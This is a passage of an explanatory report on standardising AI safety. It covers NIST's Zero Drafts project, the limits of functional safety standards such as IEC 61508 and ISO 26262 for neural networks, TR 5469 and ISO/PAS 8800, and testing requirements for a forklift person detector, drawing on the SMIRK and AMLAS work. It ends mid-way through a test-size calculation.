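NIST warns that a standard written ahead of the science may be unhelpful, counterproductive or "even technically incoherent". Each of these could happen with the forklift. Suppose a committee wants a robustness test for person detectors and chooses artificially blurred images because they are easy to produce. If the blur is little like real dust on a lens, the test is unhelpful. If makers tune their detectors to the blur and the detectors get worse in dim light, it is counterproductive. A rule that the forklift's decision must never change when the image changes slightly would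 be incoherent, because a slight change can be the difference between a person just outside the three-metre limit and one just inside it, where the decision has to change.

A bad test does more damage in a cited harmonised standard, because a forklift that passed the blur test could then get a presumption of conformity.

Waiting also causes problems. AI standards usually trail the technology, so the forklift will already be in use in warehouses while researchers look for a better test. Each maker then has to devise its own test, which is hardest for small companies. Countries may also write separate rules. NIST attributes the variety of national and regional approaches partly to the lack of international standards work on some key topics.

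A committee can also publish a standard on time and still leave developers without guidance. It might write, "The provider shall test robustness using state-of-the-art methods." This clause is useful and won't go out of date quickly if engineers already agree on good methods, but without that agreement it adds almost nothing to the law. One forklift maker could choose the blur test and another could drive the machine through a dusty hall, and an assessor would have no basis for rejecting either.

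People's views on readiness can depend on their interests. A company that sells tests gains from an early standard, while a company whose product might fail them gains from delay. In its slides, NIST encourages Americans to "help form coalitions to push back on ill-founded work" in standards bodies. Such coalitions could stop a bad standard, but companies could also call a sound standard ill-founded because it is inconvenient for them.

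Neither side has much evidence from earlier AI standards. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, Lane (2026) notes that no formal or shared method exists for measuring how standards affect innovation and trust. She suggests setting out how a standard should lead to its goals, taking measurements before and after, and comparing affected organisations with similar unaffected ones. Someone would have to collect the first measurements before the standard is published. Lane also points out that adoption may be low because companies have not heard of the standard or because it is not fit for purpose. Only the second cause would suggest that the committee wrote it badly or too soon.

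The case for waiting is strongest for pass marks with legal consequences, because a mistake there can endanger people and is slow to correct. It is much weaker for vocabulary and descriptions of existing methods, which researchers also need to compare their results. Waiting makes sense only if someone is doing the missing research.

### Options between a full standard and nothing

A committee that is unsure about the science can publish something less than a full set of performance requirements. For the robustness of the forklift's detector, it could choose among these:

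| Option | What the committee commits to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report | A description of the known tests and their weaknesses | Whether anyone should use them |
| Framework standard | Common terms and a way of choosing tests | The tests themselves |
| Process standard | Steps that every maker must take, such as recording which disturbances it tested | How well the detector must perform |
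| Technical specification | A particular test, as a provisional requirement | Whether the test will become part of a full standard |
| Publicly available specification | A particular test, and a decision within six years to convert the document or withdraw it | Which of the two it will be |
| Standard with replaceable parts | A fixed core, with details in separate profiles | What later profiles will contain |

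A process standard would at least make developers think about the hazard and keep a record that others can examine. A technical specification would do more, because developers would all run the same test and the committee could learn from the results.

These options help engineers more than they help companies facing a legal deadline. In the EU, a technical specification from a standards body does not give a presumption of conformity, so if the forklift maker followed one on robustness, it would still have to show for itself that it met the legal requirements. That puts pressure on European committees to publish a full standard even when a provisional document would fit the evidence better.

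### The Zero Drafts project

NIST has tried to shorten the process by doing more of the work before a standards body gets involved. People had repeatedly told it that AI standards were needed quickly, and also that they required expertise from many who don't normally take part in standardisation. These aims conflict, because consulting more people usually takes longer. In March 2025 NIST announced a pilot project to write "zero drafts", which are thorough proposals for standards. It works as follows:

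1. NIST proposes topics and asks the public which to prioritise, how to limit them and what material to build on.
2. For each topic it selects, it publishes an outline or concept paper.
3. It writes a first full draft using the comments.
4. It revises the draft after further rounds of comments.
5. It submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a new project.

NIST offered four topics and chose two: testing, and the documentation of models and datasets. It set aside concepts and terminology for AI systems, and technical measures against the risks of AI-generated content. Besides readiness, NIST considered public comments and tried to avoid overlap with existing projects.

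The documentation draft is further along. NIST published an outline in September 2025, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025). The first full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), followed in July 2026. Its templates for describing a model or dataset to the public include requirements that someone can check, but it offers only recommendations for the process of producing the documentation. Profiles can extend the templates, so users could add fields for a particular kind of model without rewriting the core. Comments closed on 16 September, and the July text appears to be the latest public version as of early December 2026.

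Amironesei and Dunietz cover models and datasets but not whole AI systems, because NIST judged documentation practices for systems to be "less mature" and found little literature to build on. In its response to the outline, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, had asked for clearer guidance on documenting whole systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The omission matters for safety because a buyer could learn from the templates how the forklift's neural network was trained but nothing about its brakes or stopping distance. For a chatbot, the draft does not cover any separate filter that blocks dangerous answers.

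NIST's reason is serious, though. It couldn't find a principled way to include some components and exclude others, and it invited reviewers to suggest one. A standard on models alone is useful if readers understand that it doesn't describe the whole product.

The draft on testing was still an outline when NIST last updated the project's page at the end of July 2026, a year after the outline came out. NIST proposes a framework standard that would define terms and help organisations turn their objectives into requirements and choose suitable methods. The standard would not prescribe methods, because NIST considers the field to be "developing too rapidly", but NIST plans to summarise current methods in an appendix.

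The definitions would still be useful. *Verification* checks whether a system meets its specification, and *validation* checks whether it is suitable for its intended use. The forklift would pass verification if it braked for people within three metres, as specified, but it could fail validation in a warehouse where people step out from behind racks 1.5 metres ahead. NIST uses *testing* to mean only one method of evaluation, with a strictly specified and repeatable procedure.

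The outline also describes limits that better drafting of standards cannot remove. Evaluators often can't split an AI system into units and check each one separately. Results are often probabilistic and may go out of date when the system or its surroundings change. Some objectives cannot be turned into testable criteria with the rigour that high-stakes uses require.

A finished zero draft still has several steps ahead of it. NIST will submit both drafts to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. INCITS/AI then has to propose the project, and SC 42 has to accept it before the usual drafting and voting, in which NIST is one participant among many. About 21 months after the announcement, NIST's effort has not yet been shown to save time. It may do so later if the public comments have already settled disputes that would otherwise slow down SC 42, but committee members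 who took no part in the consultation may reopen them.

### What would move interpretability up a tier

Interpretability is one topic that many people want to standardise before they know what to require. NIST distinguishes *explainability* (providing information about how and why a system reached its decisions) from *interpretability* (enabling people to understand how to act on its output). Researchers have proposed many techniques for explainability, but according to NIST, evidence is lacking about how useful each one is and for what purpose. Developing more techniques would therefore do little to make the topic ready for a standard.

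The first requirement is a specific purpose, such as helping engineers find out why the forklift's detector misses people. A common technique produces a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced the network. Suppose the heat maps suggest that the network recognises workers mainly by their reflective vests. Engineers can check this by editing the vests out of the images. If the network still finds the workers just as often, the heat maps were misleading.

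A heat map can be accurate and still have little practical use, so researchers would also need to test whether it helps. They could give engineering teams 20 detectors, each with a flaw known to the researchers, along with ordinary test results, and provide heat maps to only half of the teams. If the teams with heat maps found 16 flaws on average and the others found 15, a requirement to produce heat maps would be hard to justify. If the figures were 16 and 8, and other laboratories got similar results with different detectors, a committee would have good grounds for a technical specification limited to using heat maps to find flaws in detectors.

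Comparing explainability methods with ordinary test results is important because NIST suggests considering whether testing and transparency could bring similar benefits. If they do, a standard on explainability is less necessary, even if the science improves.

Even if the technique helps engineers, it may not help anyone else. A warehouse supervisor who has to decide whether to restart a stopped forklift needs to know whether someone is still in its path. Researchers would have to measure how often supervisors make the right decision with and without an explanation. Asking supervisors whether they find the explanation helpful wouldn't be enough, because a convincing one could lead them to restart the forklift when they shouldn't. Interpretability will therefore probably become ready for standards one use at a time, and a committee could write a specification for engineers years before it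 knew what to require for supervisors.

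## Why existing functional safety standards do not fit machine-learning components

Engineers already apply detailed functional safety standards to systems whose failure can kill people, such as chemical plants and car brakes. A committee writing rules for the forklift's person detector would probably try to extend one of these standards before writing a new one. Much of their content carries over to a neural network, but some of their central methods depend on things a neural network lacks, such as a complete specification and code that a reviewer can follow.

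### How a hazard leads to a list of methods

IEC 61508 is the general functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems, including their software. Engineers analyse the hazards and define a *safety function* for each one, such as stopping the forklift before it reaches a person. How much risk the function must remove determines its *safety integrity level* (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function in continuous use, SIL 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average, and each higher level lowers that limit by a factor of ten.

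Engineers can calculate a failure rate for hardware because relays and chips fail at random, at rates known from experience. Software fails because of design mistakes, and it fails again whenever the same circumstances return. Nobody can reliably calculate how many such mistakes remain, so for software the integrity level mainly determines which development methods engineers should use. The car and medical device industries have adapted this principle (Pouget and Zuhdi, *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

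The car industry's version is ISO 26262, with levels from A to D. As with machinery, engineers rate each hazardous event by severity, exposure and the chance of avoiding harm. The worst rating on all three gives level D, and lowering any one of them by a step gives level C. The standard then marks techniques as recommended or highly recommended for each level. For error handling, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) report in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that the only highly recommended technique at level C is graceful degradation, in which a faulty system keeps working with reduced functions. Level D adds independent parallel redundancy, in which a separate system does the same job.

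Development follows a *V model*. Engineers work down one side of the V, from safety requirements to software architecture to individual units of code. They then work up the other side, testing the units, then the assembled software, and finally whether the software meets the safety requirements.

A neural network's errors don't fit the division between random hardware failures and design mistakes. The forklift's detector might miss a person in one image out of 10,000, which looks like a random failure rate. But it would miss the same person in the same image every time, as a design mistake would, and engineers could not find a faulty line of code to correct. At ten images a second with someone always in view, the detector would miss a person 3.6 times an hour, while a SIL 2 function must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. Demonstrating that rate would take an enormous amount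 of testing. Because a single miss is usually harmless, engineers also need an argument that connects the error rate per image to the rate of dangerous failures, and IEC 61508 doesn't provide one.

### What learned components lack

Functional safety standards assume that engineers can fully specify what a component should do. Salay and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Spanfelner and others, argue that recognising a pedestrian may be "inherently unspecifiable", because people learn such categories partly from examples. A rule that covers standing and walking adults must also cover wheelchair users and children in costumes. Partial specifications are possible. For example, Salay and colleagues suggest rejecting any supposed pedestrian more than nine feet tall, but even that rule could wrongly reject a tall man with a child on his shoulders.

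The standards also assume that engineers can trace each requirement through the design to the code. They can do this for the forklift's braking software, but developers train the network on a collection of images instead of writing it to meet individual requirements. If they add 5,000 pictures of crouching workers, no separate part of the network corresponds to those pictures, and the addition may change how the network responds to people carrying boxes. Developers therefore can't test the change for crouching workers without also considering its effect on other cases.

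Under existing functional safety standards, reviewers are supposed to be able to read a component's logic. A neural network's logic consists of numerical weights, often millions, that rarely correspond to reasons a person would recognise. Retraining can also produce very different weights, even from the same training images, so engineers may not be able to reuse an earlier safety assessment.

The usual measures of test coverage are also much less useful for neural networks. IEC 61508 includes measures of how many of a program's statements and branches the tests have run. But a typical neural network has few branches, and processing a single picture of an empty aisle can run almost all of its code. Testers could then report nearly 100% coverage without showing the network a picture of a person.

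Participants in a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation noted that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, gives guarantees but scales poorly and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning (*Science of Safe AI*, 2025). An engineer may be able to prove that slightly brightening an image won't change the network's answer, but proving that the network finds every person would first require a mathematical definition of a person.

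### How much of the car standard still applied in 2017

Salay and colleagues checked how much of the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 would work for machine learning. Its software part lists 75 development techniques, 34 of which apply to individual units. They sorted these 34 by whether they work unchanged, need adapting, or don't apply.

Testing with extreme input values works unchanged, because the tester doesn't need to know what is inside the component. Deliberately introducing faults also works unchanged, and in a network this can mean breaking connections or altering weights. A walk-through, in which reviewers go through the code together, needs adapting. About 40% of the techniques don't apply at all, including a rule against using the same variable name for more than one thing.

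The 40% shows how closely the standard is tied to conventional programming, but it doesn't measure how much safety is lost. A network has no variable names to confuse, so nothing is lost by dropping that rule. But the rule's purpose, to help people understand the program well enough to spot mistakes, still matters. Salay and colleagues therefore recommended that the standard describe what a technique should achieve, for instance by calling for "accepted clarity increasing" techniques. This would let developers use methods suited to neural networks, but make compliance harder to check. Assessors can easily agree on whether a variable name occurs twice, but they may well disagree about whether a heat map makes a network clearer.

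They also wanted ISO 26262 to discourage *end-to-end* learning, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands, because it leaves no separate components to assess. For functions at high integrity levels, they proposed using several recognisers with different models and training data, so that disagreement would reveal a possible error. Finally, they wanted a broader definition of hazard, because ISO 26262 covers only harm from malfunctions and can miss drivers' over-reliance on an assistance system that works as designed.

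*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) went through the software part of ISO 26262 requirement by requirement, adapted the existing text and proposed new requirements for the gaps. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards caused by performance limits in a system that is working as designed, and has an annex on machine learning. The general functional safety standards changed more slowly. In 2024, ISO and IEC still reported that mature standards in the field did not deal with AI, and that some explicitly prohibited it.

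### How TR 5469 classifies AI

SC 42, the international AI committee, published ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, in January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical Indian edition. TR 5469 is a preparatory document in the strict sense, since it sets no requirements. While SC 42 was still writing it, KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* described it as the first ISO and IEC document to lay down principles for developing and examining AI-based safety functions. (KAN represents occupational safety interests in German standardisation.)

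SC 42 offers an example of a classification scheme that considers what the AI does and whether anyone knows how to make it safe enough. The *usage level* describes the AI's role:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible forklift example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A network whose output triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make decisions automatically | A program that warns a technician about worn brakes |
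| B1 | Used only to develop a function that can make decisions automatically | A coding assistant that writes the braking software |
| B2 | Used only to develop a function that can't | A coding assistant that writes the brake-wear warning |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A route planner that may choose crowded aisles |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A program that counts pallets on a separate computer |

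The *technology class* describes what methods are available. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods to reduce the risk sufficiently, and engineers can identify them. For Class III, no known methods are adequate. One product can contain components of different classes. The ordinary software library that runs a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

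Together, the level and the class indicate how to proceed:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Apply existing standards | Apply existing principles and add methods suited to the use | No adequate methods known in 2024 |
| D | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards |

At levels A1 to C, the scheme allows only systems that finish learning before they go into use. A system at level D may keep learning because it can't affect the safety function.

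The scheme doesn't replace integrity levels. A forklift's braking network is A1 whether its failure would cause a bruise or a death, so engineers still need the hazard analysis to find out how severe the harm could be. Using AI also doesn't change how safe the forklift has to be.

Developers of a Class III component can mainly either wait for better methods or move the component to level D and rely on a conventional safety function. For example, an experimental network might steer the forklift while a laser scanner and simple software control the emergency stop. Even this arrangement may not reach level D, because if the network steers through crowded aisles, the emergency stop has to work more often and has more chances to fail. SC 42 gives such a change in demand on a safety system as an example of level C.

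### A person detector and a coding assistant

The forklift's person detector belongs at A1, because its output engages the brakes without human approval. Two worked examples in TR 5469 suggest that it is Class II. SC 42 assigned A1 and Class II to both a car that uses a network to interpret camera images and a driverless warehouse truck.

Unlike the forklift, the warehouse truck uses a network to estimate how far away each part of the scene is, and ordinary software to check whether anything is too close. The network doesn't have to recognise people. Engineers can specify that the distance must be correct to within a stated tolerance for a certain number of pixels, and standards for safety sensors already contain requirements of this kind. Giving the network this easier task avoids part of the specification problem, but the designers still have to show that its distances are right in dust,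 in poor light and in warehouses that don't appear in the training data.

The definition of Class II requires both that methods exist and that using them would reduce the risk enough, but SC 42's analysis of the warehouse truck shows only that methods exist. SC 42 listed desirable properties for each network, such as robustness and verifiability, and looked for methods to support them. For the truck, it worked through verifiability in detail. The suggested evidence includes test plans, statistical analysis and "predetermined stopping criteria" for testing, but no error rate, number of images or pass mark. SC 42 then stated that the same analysis could be applied to the other properties and concluded that the network was Class II.

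Suppose the forklift's maker uses an AI coding assistant to write the braking software and removes the assistant before the product goes on sale. This is B1, because the finished software decides when to brake. It seems to fit Class I rather than Class II or III, provided that engineers check the generated code, which they can read and test in the usual way. The assistant itself is probably a large neural network that existing standards can't fully deal with, but SC 42 would treat even a machine-learned model as Class I if engineers can analyse and verify it. An AI tool that helps choose the detector's training images is a more difficult case, because its mistakes would end up in a network that nobody can review line by line.

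TR 5469's findings are largely compatible with those of Salay and colleagues, though the report can also appear more optimistic about existing methods. An annex goes through the software techniques in IEC 61508 and marks most of them as applicable to AI, but SC 42 wrote it for Class I elements. For instance, SC 42 found that coding rules suit the underlying software libraries but are "very difficult" to apply to models.

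### What standards bodies have done since

A technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn TR 5469 into requirements. Its proposal, *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems*, which the British Standards Institution put out for comment, argued that gaps in the general functional safety standards make it hard for industries to adopt AI. The proposal covers the same three uses as TR 5469: AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a development tool. It also covers AI tools that verify safety functions.

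In May 2024, ISO and IEC split the project into three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. Developers will use the requirements alongside the functional safety standard for their product, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from DIN, Germany's standards body. The examples, in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, were at the committee draft stage when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The series is therefore taking years to complete, even though TR 5469 provided a detailed starting point.

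The car industry moved faster. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, came out in December 2024, less than a year after TR 5469, which had partly inspired it. Besides systematic errors and random hardware errors, it covers "output insufficiencies" of AI elements, a separate category for failures such as a detector that runs as programmed but misses someone. The document also deals with training data, system architecture, and the design of metrics and thresholds. It covers machine learning in general, without detail on deep neural networks, and gives no specific guidance on AI development tools such as the coding assistant.

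ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, so ISO had six years to convert or withdraw it. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 and has abandoned plans for two further specifications. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two parts of a full international standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 will define terms and concepts, and Part 2 will set general requirements for all types of AI. Later parts are to set more detailed requirements for machine learning. Carmakers may therefore have an agreed safety process well before an agreed test for a pedestrian detector.

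EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has published guidance built around *learning assurance*. This extends the V model into a W, in which developers specify and check the data, train the model and verify it, and verify it again once it is running on the aircraft's computer. EASA's 2024 guidance covers AI that assists people or works with them, but not more autonomous systems. In December 2024, SAE International, an engineers' association, and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, published a joint taxonomy of AI in aeronautical systems. The taxonomy helps engineers and regulators describe a system consistently, but they can't use it to judge whether the system is safe enough to fly.

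### New methods and remaining gaps

These documents replace some of the broken assumptions with methods that engineers can use now:

| Old assumption | New method | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A complete specification exists | Specify the data and the operating conditions | Whether the data represent everyone the machine will meet |
| Each requirement leads to particular code | Link each hazard to particular training and test data | What effect those data had on the network |
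| Reviewers can follow the logic | Check how developers built the network, and add an independent safety monitor | Whether the network gives right answers for reasons that will hold elsewhere |
| Code coverage shows how thorough the tests are | Measure coverage of situations | Which situations matter and how many are enough |
| Tested behaviour stays the same | Stop learning before use, watch for changed conditions and retest updates | How much change makes the old tests invalid |

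The new approach to coverage is probably the most practical. TR 5469 suggests listing the conditions that could cause each hazard and, for moderately demanding uses, testing every pair of values from different conditions. Suppose testers vary five conditions (the worker's posture, clothing and distance, the lighting, and the background), with four values for each. There are 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen ones include every pair. That makes testing manageable and gives laboratories a definite coverage criterion to agree on.

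But those 16 combinations include at most a quarter of the possible groups of three, so the tests could easily miss a detector that fails only for crouching workers in dark clothing under dim light. SC 42 suggests testing larger groups where the risk is more severe, but leaves the choice to whoever sets the coverage standard. Testing combinations also can't reveal a problem with reflective floors if floors weren't on the list of things to vary.

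An independent monitor can help where testing falls short. If a laser scanner stops a forklift for any nearby obstacle, fewer mistakes by the forklift's machine-learning detector will injure someone. But this works only if the monitor has a simple rule to enforce. A monitor that reliably detected wrong diagnoses from a medical network would be about as hard to build as the network itself.

### The detail in mature standards

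Pouget and Zuhdi compared AI standards with those in established sectors and found the AI standards far less precise. Their best example from an established sector is the EU's specifications for tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV. These state how many experiments to run, whether experts or laypeople should administer the test, what to measure and which results count as a pass. An IEEE standard on AI transparency, by contrast, defines five measurable levels but doesn't tie them to risk, so a developer can't tell which level a product needs.

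Pouget and Zuhdi attribute much of the difference to the technology. Engineers can understand conventional software by examining its parts, but they have to learn about machine-learning systems mostly through testing. They also point out that IEC 61508 recommends against AI in safety-critical systems. The entry on AI that SC 42 lists from that standard is narrower. It concerns the use of AI to correct faults and is under review.

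The HIV example suggests that opaque logic doesn't by itself rule out a precise standard. A laboratory can measure how often an HIV test is right by running it on samples whose status is known, without tracing every chemical reaction inside it. A committee could similarly require forklift makers to try their detectors on a fixed set of people and situations, but it lacks agreement on which ones to include and how many misses to allow. A detector would also need a far lower error rate than a medical test does, because it makes thousands of decisions an hour and there is no time for a second test before a collision.

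Regulators have sometimes managed without this detail. Between 2015 and March 2020, 240 AI-based medical devices received the CE mark, which indicates conformity with EU rules, although no standard covered AI in such devices. Pouget and Zuhdi explain that most had narrow uses and well-defined datasets, so regulators understood them well enough to judge each one individually. Regulators might be able to do the same for a person detector used on one model of forklift in one type of warehouse. But this approach requires enough knowledgeable assessors, and two of them could still reach different verdicts on the same detector.

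## Writing and testing a safety requirement for a machine-learning component

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity", which is too vague to test. For two assessors to reach the same verdict on the forklift's person detector, a committee would need something closer to this invented clause:

> At speeds up to 2 m/s, on dry indoor floors lit to at least 100 lux, the detector shall miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the people who enter the forklift's path. It misses a person if it fails to mark them in three or more consecutive images within three metres. An independent tester shall show this with 95% confidence, using approaches that the developer has not seen. The detector passes if it misses nobody in 3,000 approaches.

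An approach here means one encounter between the forklift and a person. The three-image limit comes from the forklift's hazard analysis, but the committee has to settle everything else:

| Part of the requirement | In the draft clause | Why it is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Speed, floor and lighting | Warehouses differ in ways that nobody thought to list |
| The thing to detect | "People" | No complete definition exists |
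| What counts as a miss | Three images in a row | The right number depends on the speed and the brakes |
| Threshold | 1 in 1,000 | It involves a choice about acceptable risk |
| Test data | Approaches new to the developer | They have to resemble real use |
| Confidence level | 95% | More confidence takes more tests |
| Pass rule | No misses in 3,000 approaches | It also fails many good detectors |

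### Operating conditions and disturbances

Narrow conditions make a requirement easier to test but less useful. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) set very narrow conditions for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system they built for a driving simulator. SMIRK only has to work on rural single-lane roads, at up to 70 km/h, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and no dirt on the sensors. The conditions also allow at most one pedestrian, who has to be upright. A dusty warehouse where several people work and one of them is kneeling would break the conditions on dirt, number of pedestrians and posture.

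The committee must also specify which disturbances the detector should withstand, and these can differ even between similar products. *Lost in Vagueness* compares two studies of neural networks that look for disease in medical images. One tested a kidney cancer network against six kinds of deliberate image manipulation. The other trained a tuberculosis network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both studies used the same score, but a good result on one test is little evidence of a good result on the other. Likewise, a forklift maker could test its detector against tampering without learning how well it works in a different warehouse.

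The paper proposes that horizontal standards set common principles and that each sector have its own list of disturbances, linked to a regularly updated collection of test methods. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, similarly argue that a horizontal standard can specify kinds of tests but can't set thresholds that make sense in every sector, so sector profiles should add the numbers. For the forklift, the horizontal standard might require a test with a dirty lens, and the profile for industrial trucks would state how much light the dirt blocks and how many misses are acceptable. Neither proposal has been trialled, but the division of work is sensible because people who know warehouses are better placed to choose those numbers.

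### Who counts as a person

Salay and colleagues doubted that anyone could fully specify what a pedestrian is. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a "semantic gap" between what people intend a component to do and the requirements they manage to write down. Nobody has to close this gap for a human forklift driver, who uses judgement. When a network replaces the driver, someone has to decide whether an arm reaching out from behind a rack, a mechanic under a conveyor or a life-size figure on a poster counts as a person. Each decision adds a rule, and nobody can tell when the list of rules is complete.

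One response is to use the test images as the definition. Borg and colleagues required SMIRK to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance, but their simulator offered only eight figures, so in practice "pedestrian" meant one of those eight: six adults in casual or business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. A committee could assemble a far more varied set for warehouses, but a detector could still pass the test and then miss someone who looks unlike anyone in the set.

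Another response is to use human vision as the standard. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, start from the idea that a change to an image shouldn't affect a machine's answer if it doesn't affect a person's. They turned this into a test in four steps:

1. They chose eight kinds of change to an image, including frost, blur, brightness and noise. They used a checklist of hazards in machine vision to make sure that each could matter for safety.
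2. They measured the size of each change on a scale from 0 to 1, with a formula designed to match how much worse the image looks to people.
3. They showed images to about 2,000 people online, each for a fifth of a second, and asked whether there was a car in the picture. This let them find the point at which people's accuracy dropped significantly. For frost, it was 0.84.
4. They required that a network's accuracy on images changed by up to that amount be no lower than on the originals.

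A companion requirement is that the network give the same answer before and after the change, whether or not the answer is right. Testers can check this without knowing what is in the picture, which saves a lot of labelling.

None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. For ordinary photographs, accuracy dropped by about half a percentage point at most. The drop was often larger for small, low-resolution images, and one network's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed.

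The failures partly reflect a very strict pass rule. Hu and colleagues required 95% confidence that accuracy had not dropped at all, so a network whose accuracy truly stayed the same would still fail about 19 times out of 20. A committee could fix this by allowing a small stated drop. It would also need to set a minimum accuracy, because the rule only compares a network's accuracy before and after the change. In one of the paper's examples, a network that is correct on a third of the images both before and after the change meets the accuracy requirement.

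The thresholds don't transfer well between sets of images. The threshold for frost was 0.84 for ordinary photographs but 0.61 for the low-resolution ones. Random subsets of the human results gave much the same thresholds, so a committee could reuse them for similar images, but it would need a new experiment for warehouse cameras. Such an experiment looks feasible, since the participants spent only about 1,000 seconds in total viewing the altered images for each kind of change.

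This method improves on guessing how much blur or frost is reasonable by measuring it. But it doesn't define what counts as a person. Someone still has to choose the original pictures, and if none of them shows a mechanic under a conveyor, neither the people nor the network will be tested on that case. What people can recognise in a fifth of a second may also be too low a standard for a machine that can monitor the aisle all day.

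### What counts as a miss and how many are acceptable

Detectors usually draw a box around each person, and testers compare it with the correct box to decide whether the detector has found that person. Borg and colleagues counted a detection as correct if the area shared by the two boxes was at least half the area they covered together. If the detector drew a box around only part of a pedestrian, this rule could make it count as a false detection, although braking would have been the right response. They found that newcomers struggled with this rule and recommended training for the whole project team.

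For braking, the estimated position matters more than the shape of the box. SMIRK had to place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position, and its largest error in the final tests was under 13 centimetres. On the forklift, an error of 50 centimetres could use up the entire safety margin.

Testers also need to know the right answer for each test case. A simulator supplies it automatically, but in a warehouse somebody has to label the recordings. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead of majority vote. Labelling errors matter even more when the limit is 1 in 1,000. If labellers get 1 approach in 200 wrong, their mistakes will outnumber the misses of a detector that meets the limit.

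Hawkins and colleagues suggest setting the threshold by looking at how well existing systems perform, at other safety standards, and at the views of experts and users. AMLAS takes acceptable risk as an input and doesn't specify a number, but one of its examples requires a detector to identify people with at least 93% accuracy. Borg and colleagues adopted that figure for SMIRK and checked that it was achievable. They also limited misses within 50 metres to 7%. The team could test against these figures, but didn't derive them from how often pedestrians would be hurt.

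The draft clause's limit of 1 in 1,000 needs the same scrutiny. If ten people an hour enter the forklift's path, a detector at the limit misses someone every 100 hours on average, or every two to three weeks of single-shift work. That is acceptable only if other safeguards, such as a laser scanner or a low speed, also protect people, and the committee would have to specify them.

### Testing SMIRK against its own limits

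AMLAS is a method for gathering evidence that a learned component is safe. It has six stages: setting the scope, writing the component's safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and putting it into the complete system. At each stage, developers write down why their evidence is good enough. Together these arguments form a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

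Borg and colleagues applied all six stages to SMIRK and published the code, the data and the safety case. They identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for no reason ("ghost braking"). They generated 4,928 simulated scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with objects such as cones and boxes. They used different human figures for training and for the final tests, and engineers from a company that had not developed the model ran those tests. Hawkins and colleagues recommend this kind of separation because developers who have seen the test data may tune the model to it.

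SMIRK had an additional filter that rejected objects unlike those in its training images, to prevent ghost braking. The final tests gave these results:

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | Network with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
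| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | 1% or 3% (see below) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone made too many false detections. The filter solved that problem but increased misses within 50 metres about eighteenfold. A standard that limited only one of these errors would have favoured the version that made more of the other.

Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements, but the last row of the table casts doubt on this. Their written requirement allows at most 1% of five-image sequences to contain two or more misses, yet they compared the results with a limit of 3%. With the filter, the figure was 2.3%, which is within the 3% limit but above the 1% allowed by the requirement.

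The combined miss rate also hides differences between the three figures used in the final tests, a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Adding the filter raised the number of images in which SMIRK missed the construction worker from 54 to 2,600, compared with a rise from 74 to 87 for the woman. Nearly all the images in which it missed him showed him within 50 metres. The published counts imply that his miss rate within that range was more than 8%, above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues checked the limit separately only for the child, whom they considered the hardest case. The filter probably caused these misses because its training images included no construction workers. A forklift detector with the same flaw could miss warehouse staff because of their work clothes.

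In tests of the whole system, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which had hardly slowed before the impact. The detector had detected the pedestrian, so a stricter limit on misses would not have prevented the collision.

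Outsiders can find these discrepancies only because the team published so much. A manufacturer would probably keep most evidence of this kind confidential, so an assessor would have to look for them alone.

### How many approaches a test needs

Suppose the detector misses a proportion *p* of the people it meets. The chance that it gets through *n* independent approaches without a miss is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

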